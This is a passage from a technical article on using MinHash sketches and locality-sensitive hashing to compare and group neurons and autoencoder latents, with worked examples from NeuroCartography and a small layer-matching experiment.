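| A stores | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | empty | 11 |
| B stores | empty | 6 | 8 | 5 | empty | empty |

The fifth bin is empty for both neurons, so it contains no information about their overlap and we leave it out. Two of the other five bins match, so the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. Li and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is slightly below that of MinHash when the union count $M$ is much larger than $K$.

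Each active input now takes one step instead of $K$. For our layer of half-active neurons, building the sketches therefore takes 2 billion steps instead of 1.5 trillion. Building and comparing them takes 3.6 billion steps in total, about an eighteenth as many as the exact comparison. So sketching can be faster than exact comparison even for a single layer, although it only saves about a minute.

The gain also depends on how long the data takes to load. Li and colleagues needed about 6,000 seconds to build 500-slot MinHash sketches for 350,000 web pages, and estimated that using one ordering would take about 10 seconds. Loading the data took another 150 seconds, even in a compact format. With loading included, the whole job becomes about 38 times faster, although sketching alone becomes about 500 times faster.

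The share of bins that are empty for both neurons is about $e^{-M/K}$. It is below 1% when $M$ is five times $K$ and about 37% when they are equal. For two latents with $M = 133$ and 512 bins, it is 77%. The estimate is still good. Its variance is about half that of MinHash with 512 slots because the method never draws the same input twice.

Other uses of a sketch, such as sorting neurons into buckets by the values in their slots, require every slot to have an entry, so empty bins are a problem. Densification fixes this by copying values from full bins into empty ones. The first version copied from the nearest full bin on one side. Shrivastava (2017), in *Optimal Densification for Fast and Accurate Minwise Hashing*, showed that this version's error does not shrink to zero as the number of slots grows, because neighboring empty bins all copy the same value. Shrivastava's version uses a hash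 function to pick a random bin for each empty bin to copy from, and picks again if that bin is also empty. All neurons use the same hash function, so two neurons with the same empty bins copy from the same places.

In laptop tests on three text datasets, this method built 300-slot sketches 9 to 21 times faster than MinHash. Items averaged only 73 to 402 nonzero entries, so filling the slots was a large part of the work. With a million active inputs, the speedup should be much closer to the number of slots.

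However, copying cannot recover elements lost in the first step. Dahlgaard and colleagues give the example of a set with two elements and a sketch with 16 bins. With probability 1/16, both elements fall into the same bin, which keeps only the one that comes first. Densification then copies that element into every other bin, so the sketch describes a set with one element.

Fast similarity sketching instead repeatedly hashes the whole set until every bin has an entry. Values from later rounds always count as larger, so they never replace earlier ones. If some of the $K$ bins are still empty after $K$ rounds, each further round sends every element to one chosen bin, which guarantees that the process ends. The expected running time is proportional to the number of active inputs plus $K \log K$. A neuron with a million active inputs needs one round. A latent with 100 active inputs and 512 bins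 typically needs about 35 rounds, or 3,500 hash steps, compared with 51,200 for MinHash.

Broder's original sketch, now usually called bottom-*k*, also takes little computation to build. It keeps the *k* active inputs that come first in a single ordering. If we order the inputs by hash value instead of shuffling a list, we can go through the active inputs once and keep the *k* smallest values so far in a priority queue, a structure that gives quick access to the largest of them. *Hashing for statistics over k-partitions* (2014) criticizes this method for the variable time it takes to update the queue for each input. This hardly matters for neurons, because if a million active inputs arrive in random order and *k* is 738, only about 6,000 enter the queue, and each of the others takes one comparison.

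The same paper's more serious objection is that the entries are not aligned. The first entry of one sketch may be the tenth of another, so we have to merge two sketches to compare them, and we can't sort neurons into buckets slot by slot.

Bottom-*k* is also much less sensitive to the choice of hash function. In *Bottom-k and Priority Sampling, Set Similarity and Subset Sums with Minimal Independence*, Thorup (2013) used a simple multiply-and-add hash function to estimate the share of scattered numbers in a set of 100,000 consecutive numbers and 300 scattered ones. MinHash converged to a value 70% too high, and adding slots did not help, while bottom-*k* converged to the right answer. Thorup proves that bottom-*k*'s expected error stays within a constant factor of the error with truly random hashing, unless the expected number of matches is very small. Bottom-*k* is therefore a good choice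 for latents that stay active through long passages, because simple hash functions are most likely to be biased on such data. *Limited Independence Suffices for Large-k Min-wise Hashing* (2026) also shows that with standard polynomial hash functions, the inputs in the sketch have almost the same distribution as with fully random ones.

### Very many sparse latents

Exact counting can be fast even for an autoencoder with a million latents, which has 500 billion pairs, if few latents are active on each token. For a token with 50 active latents, we add one to the shared counts of only 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. At that rate, ten million tokens require about 12 billion additions, fewer than the 66 billion word steps for our layer of 2,048 neurons. A matrix product over the same tokens would take about 10 quintillion multiply-adds, or 12 days at 10 trillion per second.

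Comparing every pair of 512-slot sketches would take 256 trillion slot comparisons, about 20,000 times as many steps as exact counting. For two latents that each activate on a fraction $r$ of $N$ tokens, exact counting takes about $Nr^2$ additions on average, while comparing their $K$-slot sketches takes $K$ comparisons. With $r = 1/20{,}000$ and $K = 512$, sketching takes fewer steps only beyond about 200 billion tokens. Sketches are therefore useful for very large autoencoders mainly if we can avoid comparing most of the pairs.

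A sketch with $K$ slots takes less memory than a plain list of a latent's active inputs only if the latent is active on more than $K$ inputs. For a latent active on one token in 20,000, a 512-slot sketch saves memory only if the sample has more than ten million tokens.

### Activations that are too large to store

Sketching becomes more worthwhile as the sample grows. With a billion tokens and 50 active latents per token, the lists of active inputs take up 200 GB. Sketches of a million latents with 512 four-byte slots take up 2 GB, however many tokens we add. Single-pass methods, such as one-permutation hashing and bottom-*k*, can update the sketches as the model runs, so we never have to store the activations. The updates take 50 billion hash steps, compared with 1.2 trillion additions for counting pairs of active latents.

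As Balcells and colleagues showed, exact counts can also be updated during the run. The memory they need depends on the number of pairs. For 32,768 latents, one four-byte count per pair takes up 2 GB, which is manageable. For a million latents it takes up 2 TB, although leaving out pairs that are never active together reduces this. A long sample is therefore a reason to use sketches only when there are also a great many latents.

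The time saved by sketching also depends on where we build the sketches. *Sampling-Based Estimation of Jaccard Containment and Similarity* reports that when the sets are in a database, fetching and hashing the data usually take up most of MinHash's run time. It recommends sketching each batch inside the database, then fetching and combining the sketches. Similarly, we could build neuron sketches on the machine that runs the model and transfer only the sketches.

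### Many models compared later

Suppose we save 1,000 checkpoints (copies of a network from different stages of training) and want to compare the same layer across all 499,500 pairs of checkpoints. With 2,048 neurons in the layer and two million inputs, the signatures take up 512 GB and the 738-slot sketches 6 GB. For each pair of checkpoints, an exact comparison takes 131 billion word steps, since it compares every neuron in one checkpoint with every neuron in the other. Using sketches instead takes 3.1 billion slot comparisons.

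The time needed to build sketches matters much less here, because we build each one once and use it 999 times. If a hash step takes as long as a word step, even the slow construction, with 1.5 trillion hash steps per layer, saves time overall from about 25 checkpoints onward. A GPU could still do all 499,500 comparisons exactly in about five days, so the smaller storage may be the better reason to use sketches.

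To get these savings, we must choose the inputs and the orderings before making the first sketch, because every model has to process the same inputs and every sketch has to use the same orderings. We must also choose the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, because we can't change it after discarding the activations.

### Data that cannot be shared

Sketches also let two organizations compare neurons without exchanging models or full activation records. Each runs its own model on an agreed text and sends the other its sketches. *No Repetition* (2020) points out that with bottom-*k* sketches, the two sides only need to agree on a hash function and exchange their samples. For our layer, this reduces the data sent from 512 MB to about 6 MB.

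But a small sketch can still reveal most of the inputs that activate a neuron. Each full MinHash slot identifies one input that activates the neuron and shows that every earlier input in that slot's ordering does not. For a latent with 100 active inputs, 512 slots reveal more than 99 of them on average. If the inputs are patient records, for example, and the recipient can tell which record each number refers to, the sketch discloses nearly as much as the full list of active inputs.

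*Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* and *Differentially Private One Permutation Hashing and Bin-wise Consistent Weighted Sampling* (2023) address this problem with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the published sketch depends very little on any single entry in the data. The noise makes the estimate of $J$ less accurate, so stronger privacy requires using more slots or accepting more error.

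## How can sketches find groups of similar neurons in a large network?

Comparing the sketches of a million latents pair by pair is mostly wasted work, because most pairs have almost nothing in common. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids these comparisons by sorting items into buckets, so that similar items are likely to share a bucket, and comparing only items that share one. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) credits Indyk and Motwani with introducing it in 1998. Kutomanov uses the name for MinHash itself, but Kutomanov's procedure still estimates the distance between every pair of neurons, so it skips no comparisons.

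### Bands and buckets

The simplest scheme would put two neurons in the same bucket if they store the same input in slot 1. This happens with probability $J$, so the scheme would separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones poorly. It would miss a pair with $J = 0.8$ a fifth of the time and put a pair with $J = 0.1$ in the same bucket a tenth of the time.

Banding separates them better. We cut each sketch into $b$ bands of $r$ slots and give each band its own set of buckets. Two neurons share a bucket in a band if they agree on all $r$ slots, and they become a candidate pair if they share a bucket in at least one band. Here are the ten slots of neurons A and B from the earlier example, cut into five bands of two:

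| Slots | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stores | 3, 8 | 6, 2 | 2, 8 | 11, 6 | 3, 2 |
| B stores | 6, 8 | 6, 5 | 2, 8 | 8, 6 | 5, 2 |

The two neurons agree on both slots in only one band, the one with slots 5 and 6, but one matching band is enough to make them a candidate pair. If we had used two bands of five slots, they would not have been a candidate pair.

*Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, derives the probability of meeting in four steps. Suppose two neurons have Jaccard similarity $s$. They agree on every slot of a given band with probability $s^r$, so they differ somewhere in that band with probability $1 - s^r$. They differ somewhere in every band with probability $(1 - s^r)^b$. The probability that they share at least one bucket is therefore

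$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

For A and B, with $s = 0.5$, this is 76% with five bands of two and 6% with two bands of five.

The probability follows an S-shaped curve as $s$ rises from 0 to 1. The chapter approximates the similarity at which a pair has a 50% chance of matching in at least one band by $(1/b)^{1/r}$. This is slightly too high, because at that similarity the expected number of matching bands is exactly one, and with many bands the probability of at least one match is about 63%. Setting the formula equal to 1/2 gives $(1 - 2^{-1/b})^{1/r}$, or roughly $(0.69/b)^{1/r}$.

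In a Stanford lecture, Leskovec (2025) uses 20 bands of five slots to find documents that are at least 80% similar. About one in 3,000 pairs with $s = 0.8$ is missed, while 4.7% of pairs with $s = 0.3$ wrongly become candidates. Both the lecture and the chapter advise checking the candidates afterwards.

The right bands for neurons depend on how similar unrelated neurons are. This table shows the probability of sharing a bucket for three ways of cutting up 512 slots:

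| $J$ | 128 bands of 4 | 64 bands of 8 | 32 bands of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.00006% | almost 0 |
| 1/3 | 80% | 1.0% | 0.00007% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 22% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 99.999% | 60% |
| Even odds at | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

For a million latents, 64 bands of eight are a good choice. Sorting takes 64 million bucket entries. Even if every pair had a $J$ of 0.1, only about 320,000 of the 500 billion pairs would share a bucket, and most pairs of latents overlap far less than that. ReLU neurons that are active half the time are harder to sort, because random pairs have a $J$ of about 1/3. With 128 bands of four, 80% of those pairs would share a bucket, so sorting would save very little work.

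Slots with fewer bits need longer bands. Two rare, unrelated latents agree on a one-bit slot about half the time, so they agree on a band of eight slots with probability 1/256. With 64 bands, 22% of unrelated pairs would agree on at least one band.

### NeuroCartography

In an early large application of sketches to neurons, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) built *NeuroCartography*, an interactive system for exploring the concepts an image classifier has learned. They used it on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the 1.2 million images in the ImageNet dataset. They wanted to group neurons in the same layer that detect the same thing, such as dog faces, without comparing every pair.

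A neuron in this kind of network applies the same weights at many positions in an image. Its output is a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the neuron detects its pattern. Park and colleagues grouped these neurons in two passes, one based on whole images and the other on positions within images.

The image pass represents each neuron by the 200 images with the highest peaks in its activation map. Two neurons are similar if their sets overlap, as measured by $J$. Park and colleagues made a MinHash sketch of each set, cut it into 2,000 bands of three slots, and put two neurons in the same group if they shared a bucket in any band.

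This way of grouping could put neurons for cars with neurons for roads, since cars and roads often appear in the same photographs. The map pass is meant to separate them. For each group, it samples up to 100 images from the top-image sets of all the members. On each image, it marks the positions where a neuron's map is above zero and computes $J$ from those positions. The sketches now have 20 bands of 15 slots, and two neurons stay together if they share a bucket on at least one image.

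Park and colleagues ran everything on a workstation with eight GPUs in under 24 hours. Computing the activation maps took about five hours per pass, and every other step, including hashing, took less than an hour.

The sketches may not have been necessary. A sketch with 6,000 slots is 30 times as long as the list of 200 images it summarizes. The widest layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, so standard MinHash takes 1.2 billion hash steps to sketch their sets. Counting the pairs of neurons that share each image, as with sparse latents, takes at most 105 million additions. Hashing time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, as Park and colleagues emphasize, but hashing is still the slower method at this size.

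### What the settings imply

With $r = 3$ and $b = 2{,}000$, a pair has even odds of meeting at

$$\left(1 - 2^{-1/2000}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.07.$$

Two sets of 200 images have this similarity when they share about 26 images. The probability of meeting is 3% with 10 shared images and 94% with 40. The image pass is thus very permissive, but two random sets of 200 images out of 1.2 million share only 0.03 images on average, so neurons with 26 in common almost certainly respond to related content.

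Park and colleagues chose these settings by trying different values. The groups stopped changing at about 1,500 bands, as expected, since going from 1,500 to 2,000 only lowers the even-odds point from 29 shared images to 26. The number of slots per band matters much more, since going from two to five raises the even-odds point from about 7 shared images to 68. The researchers tried values in that range and settled on three because the image patches in the resulting groups looked coherent.

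The map pass looks much stricter. On a single image, 20 bands of 15 slots give even odds at a similarity of 0.80. But one match on any of up to 100 images is enough. If the hashes for different images are independent, 100 images provide 2,000 chances to match, and the even-odds point falls to 0.59. Two neurons whose maps have a similarity of 0.6 on every image stay together with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.6^{15})^{2000} \approx 61\%,$$

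compared with 0.9% for one image. If the same hash functions are used on every image and the active positions hardly change, the probability stays close to 0.9%.

Park and colleagues found that their results changed little when they sampled between 50 and 200 images. If the hashes were independent, going from 50 to 200 images would raise the probability for our pair from 38% to 85%. So either few pairs were in this range or the hashes were far from independent.

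A single unusual image can also keep two neurons in the same bucket. If their maps have a similarity of 0.9 on one image and no overlap on the other 99, they still share a bucket 99% of the time. This is more likely to happen when the maps are small. In the last layers of InceptionV1, a map has only 7 × 7 = 49 positions. If two unrelated neurons are each active at one random position on every image, there is an 87% probability that their positions match on at least one of 100 images, and their similarity on that image is 1.

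Requiring matches on several images would make the map pass stricter. If the required number of matches grew in proportion to the number of images, the pass would also be less sensitive to how many images are used.

### Do people recognize the groups?

Park and colleagues tested their groups of neurons with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question showed image patches that strongly activate six neurons. Usually five of the neurons came from one group and the sixth was chosen at random from the rest of the network. In other questions, all six were random. The workers had to select the neurons that belonged together, knowing that a question might contain three to five related neurons or none.

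Of the 99 sets of neurons, 43% came from NeuroCartography, 43% came from groups people had picked by hand, and 14% were random. Altogether, 244 workers made 3,374 judgments.

| | NeuroCartography | Hand-picked | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons wrongly included | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% (random sets) |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.5 (chance) |
| Similarity of workers' labels | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 (different groups) |

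The middle row is based on the share of workers who included each neuron, among those who saw any group. An area of 0.91 means that a randomly chosen group member had a larger share than a randomly chosen intruder 91% of the time. For the last row, workers described the groups in their own words, and a language model measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning.

These results are good evidence that the groups look coherent. But an intruder drawn from anywhere in the network is often easy to spot, since early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to objects. An intruder from a neighboring group in the same layer would have been a harder test. The patches also show only what activates each neuron most strongly, which is the same kind of evidence Park and colleagues used to form the groups. And the experiment could not show how many similar neurons the hashing had failed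 to group together, or whether an exact comparison would have produced better groups.

### Chains of matches

Within a single band, sharing a bucket is transitive. If neurons A and B agree on all the slots of a band, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. This isn't true across bands, because A can share a bucket with B in one band while B shares a bucket with C in another. If we put every matching pair in the same group and allow each neuron only one group, A and C end up together even if they have nothing in common.

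Very similar neurons can form such chains. For example, ten neurons could each be active on 90 consecutive inputs, with each neuron's run starting ten inputs after the previous one's. Neighbors share 80 of the 100 inputs that activate at least one of them, so their $J$ is 0.8, and 64 bands of eight will almost certainly link every pair of neighbors. Yet the first and last neurons share no inputs. By the triangle inequality, each link with $J = 0.8$ adds at most 0.2 to the Jaccard distance from the first neuron. This bound reaches 1 after five links, so it no longer guarantees any overlap.

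In the image pass, two links are enough to put a cat neuron and a car neuron in one group. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might share 50 top images with the cat neuron and another 50 with the car neuron. Each of these pairs has a $J$ of 0.14 and meets 99.7% of the time. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assign it to several groups.

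Language models have mixed neurons too. *NeuronScope* (2026) found that the text segments that activate one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B form several well-separated clusters of meaning.

Accidental matches can also form chains, and the risk grows with the number of neurons. In a layer of 2,048 neurons with $J = 1/3$ for unrelated pairs, 64 bands of eight match each neuron with about 20 unrelated ones. If these matches are roughly independent, random graph theory implies that chains will almost certainly connect the whole layer. Chains stay small only if each neuron matches fewer than one unrelated neuron on average. With 32 bands of 16, the average is 0.0015.

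Checking the candidates removes accidental matches, but dissimilar neurons can still end up in the same group if a chain of similar pairs connects them. One way to prevent this is to require every member of a group to be similar to every other member. If we require a $J$ of at least 0.6, the ten neurons in the sliding example split into groups of at most three. The boundaries between these groups are arbitrary, though, because the neurons form a continuum.

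The map pass can separate neurons that the image pass wrongly grouped together, but it never merges groups. Park and colleagues found that the image pass grouped detectors for curves of different orientations, and the map pass then separated them because they are active at different positions. But the map pass works less well on a large group. If 50 neurons have top-image sets that barely overlap, the group has nearly 10,000 images, and a sample of 100 includes only about two from each neuron's set. Most of the images used to compare two neurons would then come from other neurons' top-image sets.

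### What top-image sets leave out

A top-image set of 200 images is one in 6,000 of the dataset. If a neuron is active on 30% of the images, the set includes about one in 1,800 of the images that activate it. Two neurons can therefore be active on the same images but have no top images in common. For example, both might be active on the same 100,000 photographs of dogs, but one most active on terriers and the other on hounds. Their signatures would have a $J$ of 1, while their top-image sets may have a $J$ of 0. Even if each neuron's top images were a random sample of the 100,000 photographs, the two sets would share only 0.4 images on average.

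The opposite error is also possible, because two neurons with the same 200 top images may have little in common on the hundreds of thousands of images that activate them more weakly. The map pass counts any activation above zero, however weak, but only on images from the group's top-image sets.

Larger sets would include more of each neuron's behavior and, as Park and colleagues note, reveal more similar pairs. But no single size suits every neuron, and with a million images per set, nearly all the sets would overlap heavily because each would contain most of the dataset. Park and colleagues chose 200 as the largest size that gave good groups in a reasonable time.

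They also developed a way to relate neurons across layers without hashing. For each image, they list the neurons whose top-image sets include it, shuffle the list, and pair neighboring neurons. They then train a vector for each neuron so that paired neurons have similar vectors. The number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The method relies on indirect links, so if neuron A is paired with B and B with C, it treats A and C as related. This makes it vulnerable to the same mixed neurons that create chains between buckets.

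### Hashing and grouping in 2025 and 2026

Few recent projects appear to use hashing to group neurons or latents by what activates them. In most recent work that hashes neurons, the goal is to run or train networks more efficiently.

*HASTE* (Meiner, Mehnert and Condurache, 2026) merges similar channels of an image network while it is running. For each small patch of a layer's input, it hashes every channel's values by recording which side of each of $L$ random hyperplanes they lie on. Channels with the same results share a bucket, and the network uses their average. Two channels at an angle $\theta$ share a bucket with probability $(1 - \theta/\pi)^L$. This saved 46% of the arithmetic in one network, with a 1.25% loss in accuracy. The groups apply to only one patch, so they do not provide a lasting list of similar neurons.

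*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) uses hashing to find the neurons likely to respond to a given input, in layers with up to hundreds of thousands of neurons. It compares neurons with inputs, not with each other. It checks several neighboring buckets in one table instead of one bucket in each of 50 tables, which cuts the memory for the tables by a factor of 50.

Researchers trying to understand a model have also grouped its units by other methods. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a graph for each latent in an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, linking tokens that often occur together near strong activations. It then groups latents with similar graphs. This produced groups for punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code-like templates. Such a method can group latents that are never active on the same token, which no estimate of $J$ could do.

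The largest recent example is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), who ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and kept the five most influential neurons in each of 30 layers for each prompt. They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together. The 430,000 neurons in these layers form about 92 billion pairs, and comparing 512-slot sketches for all of them would take 47 trillion slot comparisons. Exact counting takes only 112 billion additions, because each prompt has just 150 neurons and therefore about 11,000 pairs to count. Exact counting takes little computation with sparse latents for the same reason.

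Some neurons are influential on so many prompts that they appear alongside almost every other neuron. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far each pair's count exceeds what the two neurons' individual frequencies would predict. They then group the neurons with the Leiden algorithm, which is less prone to chains than merging every matching pair. In their version, merging two groups is worthwhile only if the average strength of all links between them, counting missing links as zero, exceeds a chosen threshold, so one strong link between two large groups is not enough.

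No single threshold suited every group. Shilov and colleagues counted a prompt as covered if a group passed two tests in at least one layer: removing the group changed the model's prediction, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons preserved the prediction. The best single threshold covered 5.7% of new prompts, and six thresholds together covered 10.3%.

The method for choosing the five neurons per layer mattered even more. The main score multiplies a neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the model's prediction to that activation. In a test with one million prompts, groups based on this score covered 9.9% of new prompts. Groups based on activation size alone covered 2.7%, slightly less than the 2.9% covered when neurons were shuffled between the main score's groups.

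## How often do sketch errors change which neurons are matched?

When Kutomanov matched two layers of 32 neurons, using 512-slot sketches instead of exact similarities gave four neurons in each layer a different partner. Matches between larger layers are probably more sensitive to sketch errors, because each neuron has more candidates with nearly the same similarity.

### Matching two layers one to one

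Kutomanov matches each neuron in one layer to a different neuron in the other so as to minimize the sum of the pairs' Jaccard distances, $1 - J$. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways to match two layers of 32 neurons, too many to try. Harold Kuhn's 1955 Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of neurons.

Here are the distances between two neurons in one layer and two in another:

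| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Every arrangement uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting the same number from a whole row lowers every total distance by that amount and doesn't change which arrangement has the smallest total. The same is true of columns. We subtract 0.10 from the first row and 0.15 from the second, which leaves (0, 0.70) and (0, 0.75). Then we subtract 0.70 from the second column, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.05). Next we look for zeros that don't share a row or column. A1–B2 and A2–B1 qualify, and no arrangement can have a smaller total because no entry is negative. Their original distances add up to 0.95, compared with 1.00 for the other arrangement. Larger tables often have too few such zeros at this stage, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there are enough.

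A1 and B1 are the closest pair in the table, but the matching with the smallest total distance doesn't pair them. This kind of matching therefore doesn't always pair a neuron with the one most similar to it.

Kutomanov defines the layer distance as the mean distance of the matched pairs, which is 0.475 here. It ranges from 0, when all partners have identical signatures, to 1, when no partners are ever active together. If one layer has more neurons than the other, the unmatched neurons don't affect the distance.

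### The experiment

Kutomanov trained two small networks to decide whether a point in a square lies inside an ellipse. The square runs from −10 to 10 in both directions, and the ellipse is $x_1^2/9 + x_2^2/16 = 1$. Each network had two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors were held at length 1. After 20 passes through the training data, both networks classified about 99% of the test points correctly. (The ellipse covers about 9% of the square, so a network that always answered "outside" would score about 91%.)

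Kutomanov recorded which neurons were active on each of 16,000 points and made a 512-slot MinHash sketch of every neuron. Over the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs with one neuron from each network, the sketch distances had a mean absolute error of 0.0136 and a root mean square error of 0.0173.

These errors are about what theory predicts. The mean square error should be the average of $J(1-J)$ over the pairs, divided by 512, so the root mean square error should be no more than 0.0221. The earlier formula for neurons with zero bias, $J = (\pi - \theta)/(\pi + \theta)$, gives a closer prediction. With two inputs and random weight vectors, all angles are equally likely, and the average of $J(1-J)$ is 0.159. This gives a root mean square error of 0.0176 and, if the errors are roughly normal, a mean absolute error of 0.0134. The sketches clearly worked as they should, though such close agreement is partly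 luck, because Kutomanov's neurons have biases and trained weights.

### Which neurons changed partners

Kutomanov ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the sketch distances and once on the exact ones, and printed both matchings. They agree on 28 of the 32 pairs. The other four pairs come from two swaps:

| Neuron in network 1 | Partner by sketch | Sketch distance | Partner by exact comparison | Exact distance |
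|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.398 | 29 | 0.315 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.350 | 3 | 0.420 |
| 19 | 4 | 0.834 | 5 | 0.820 |
| 28 | 5 | 0.756 | 4 | 0.825 |

None of these neurons has a close counterpart. Every neuron whose exact partner is less than 0.3 away kept that partner. The 28 unchanged pairs also have more accurate sketch distances than average, with a mean absolute error of 0.008, because the error shrinks as $J$ approaches 1.

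The first swap was between two nearly equal options. For neurons 4 and 6, the matches based on sketches have a total sketch distance of 0.748, and the matches based on exact distances have a total exact distance of 0.735. The printed tables don't include the exact distances for the sketch-based matches, but if they also add up to about 0.748, the two options differ by only 0.013.

In the second swap, the pairs chosen using the sketch have a total sketch distance of 1.590. Their total exact distance must be at least 1.645, because otherwise the exact matching would have included them too. The sketch therefore underestimated the total by at least 0.055, which is more than two standard errors if the errors in the two distances are independent. Underestimates like this are typical when the option with the lowest estimate is chosen.

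### Two conflicting sets of layer distances

Kutomanov gives the layer distance in the text as 0.1696 from sketches and 0.1560 from exact comparison. In the printed matchings, however, the 32 sketch distances average 0.180 and the 32 exact distances average 0.183, which makes the exact layer distance the larger of the two instead of the smaller.

Kutomanov doesn't mention the discrepancy. The text and the tables may come from different training runs. The gap between the two values in the text, 0.0136, equals the mean absolute error over all 1,024 pairs, which may be a coincidence.

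The values in the tables are more plausible than those in the text. If the errors of the 32 pairs are roughly independent, the sketch estimate of the exact matching's mean distance has a standard error of about 0.0026. The sketch's own matching minimizes the sketch distance, so its mean sketch distance can't be higher than that estimate. The text puts the sketch value 0.0136 above the exact one, which would require the sketches to overestimate the exact matching's mean distance by about five standard errors. In the tables, the sketch value is 0.003 below the exact one, a difference of about one standard error.

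Kutomanov interprets the layer distance as a sign that the two layers are fairly similar, but unrelated layers might score about as well. Suppose both layers had 32 neurons with zero bias and random weight vectors, and the inputs were rotationally symmetric. Thirty-two random directions cover a circle quite densely, and by a rough calculation the best matching would leave an average angle of about 20 degrees between partners, which corresponds to a distance of $2 \times 20/(180 + 20) = 0.2$. The baseline for Kutomanov's layers is probably higher because neurons can also differ in their biases, but the experiment doesn't include a comparison with unrelated layers.

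*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) includes two useful baselines for matching neurons across models in a similar way. One applies the same procedure to untrained networks. The other shuffles one model's inputs, so that each neuron keeps its activation values but they no longer line up with the other model's. With shuffled inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks would be the better baseline for Kutomanov's question, because one half of a square overlaps with another half of the same square even if the neurons are untrained.

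The experiment is also too small to show how often sketch errors change matches in general. It used one pair of networks and one set of hash functions, and each neuron had only 32 candidates, whose similarities to it varied widely.

### The best of many estimates is too high

Suppose a neuron has 2,048 candidates in another layer, all with a true $J$ of 0.3, and we estimate each similarity with 128 slots. Each estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/128} = 0.041$. The highest of 2,048 independent normal values is, on average, about 3.44 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate will be around

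$$0.3 + 3.44 \times 0.041 \approx 0.44.$$

Each estimate is unbiased, but the one we pick is biased upward because we pick it for being high. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this "winner's curse" in experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the one with the best result. The bias follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average.

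Now suppose one of the candidates is a real counterpart with $J = 0.4$. The table shows how often it has the highest estimate, if the estimates are independent and the number of matching slots follows a binomial distribution:

| Slots | Best estimate among the candidates with $J = 0.3$ | Chance that the real counterpart comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.44 | 16% |
| 512 | 0.37 | 90% |
| 2,048 | 0.34 | almost 100% |

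If we pick one of the other candidates because its estimated similarity is 0.44, that estimate is 0.14 above the neuron's true similarity, which Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. It is also 0.04 above the true similarity of the best neuron available, which they call the global winner's curse. The difference, 0.10, is the regret, which here is the similarity we lose by picking the wrong neuron.

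When the true similarities vary, a high estimate partly reflects a high true similarity. For normally distributed values, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the highest estimate exceeds its true value. The excess is the share of the variance that is noise, multiplied by the difference between the highest estimate and the average estimate. This is why, in the earlier layer of random neurons, the pair with the highest estimate (0.46) had a true $J$ of only about 0.37.

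The estimates for two candidates aren't independent, since both use the sketch of the neuron we want to match. Xiao and Cao (2026) found in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* that shared errors of this kind partly cancel in a comparison. For compressed text embeddings from one model, the variance of the comparison errors was up to 7.4 times smaller than it would be with independent errors, but for another model the factor was at most 1.10. With MinHash, much of the error cancels if the two candidates are active on mostly the same inputs. If they are active on separate parts of the inputs that activate the neuron we want to match, as in the 55–45 example, the errors add up instead.

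Xiao and Cao also show that the compressed vectors gave the wrong order more often when the true difference was small. They were wrong 48.6% of the time when the difference was less than a quarter of the typical error, and in none of the 309 comparisons where it was more than five times the typical error.

### The cost of the best matching is too low

The same bias affects the total distance of a matching. For the matching with the smallest exact total, the sketch gives an unbiased estimate of that total. The algorithm picks the matching with the smallest sketched total, which is at most as large as this estimate. On average, therefore, the smallest sketched total is at or below the true minimum. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same optimistic bias for any decision that minimizes an estimated objective. The exact total of the matching picked from the sketch is at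 or above the true minimum. On average, a sketched layer distance thus makes two layers look more similar than they are, and the pairing behind it is slightly worse than the best one.

If every estimated distance is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one, the sketched layer distance is also within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value. The matching chosen from the sketches has a mean exact distance at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimum, because the estimated mean can be up to $\varepsilon$ too low for the chosen matching and up to $\varepsilon$ too high for the best one. Hu, Nguyen and Rahimian (2026) prove a similar bound in *Matching Under Metric Privacy* for matchings of private data, where they deliberately add noise to the distances. For $n$ pairs, the expected total distance exceeds the minimum by at most $2n$ times the expected largest error in a row of the distance table.

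To get all pairs among 2,048 neurons within 0.05 with 99% confidence, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2,096,128 pairs and add up the error probabilities:

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 2{,}096{,}128/0.01)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 3{,}971.$$

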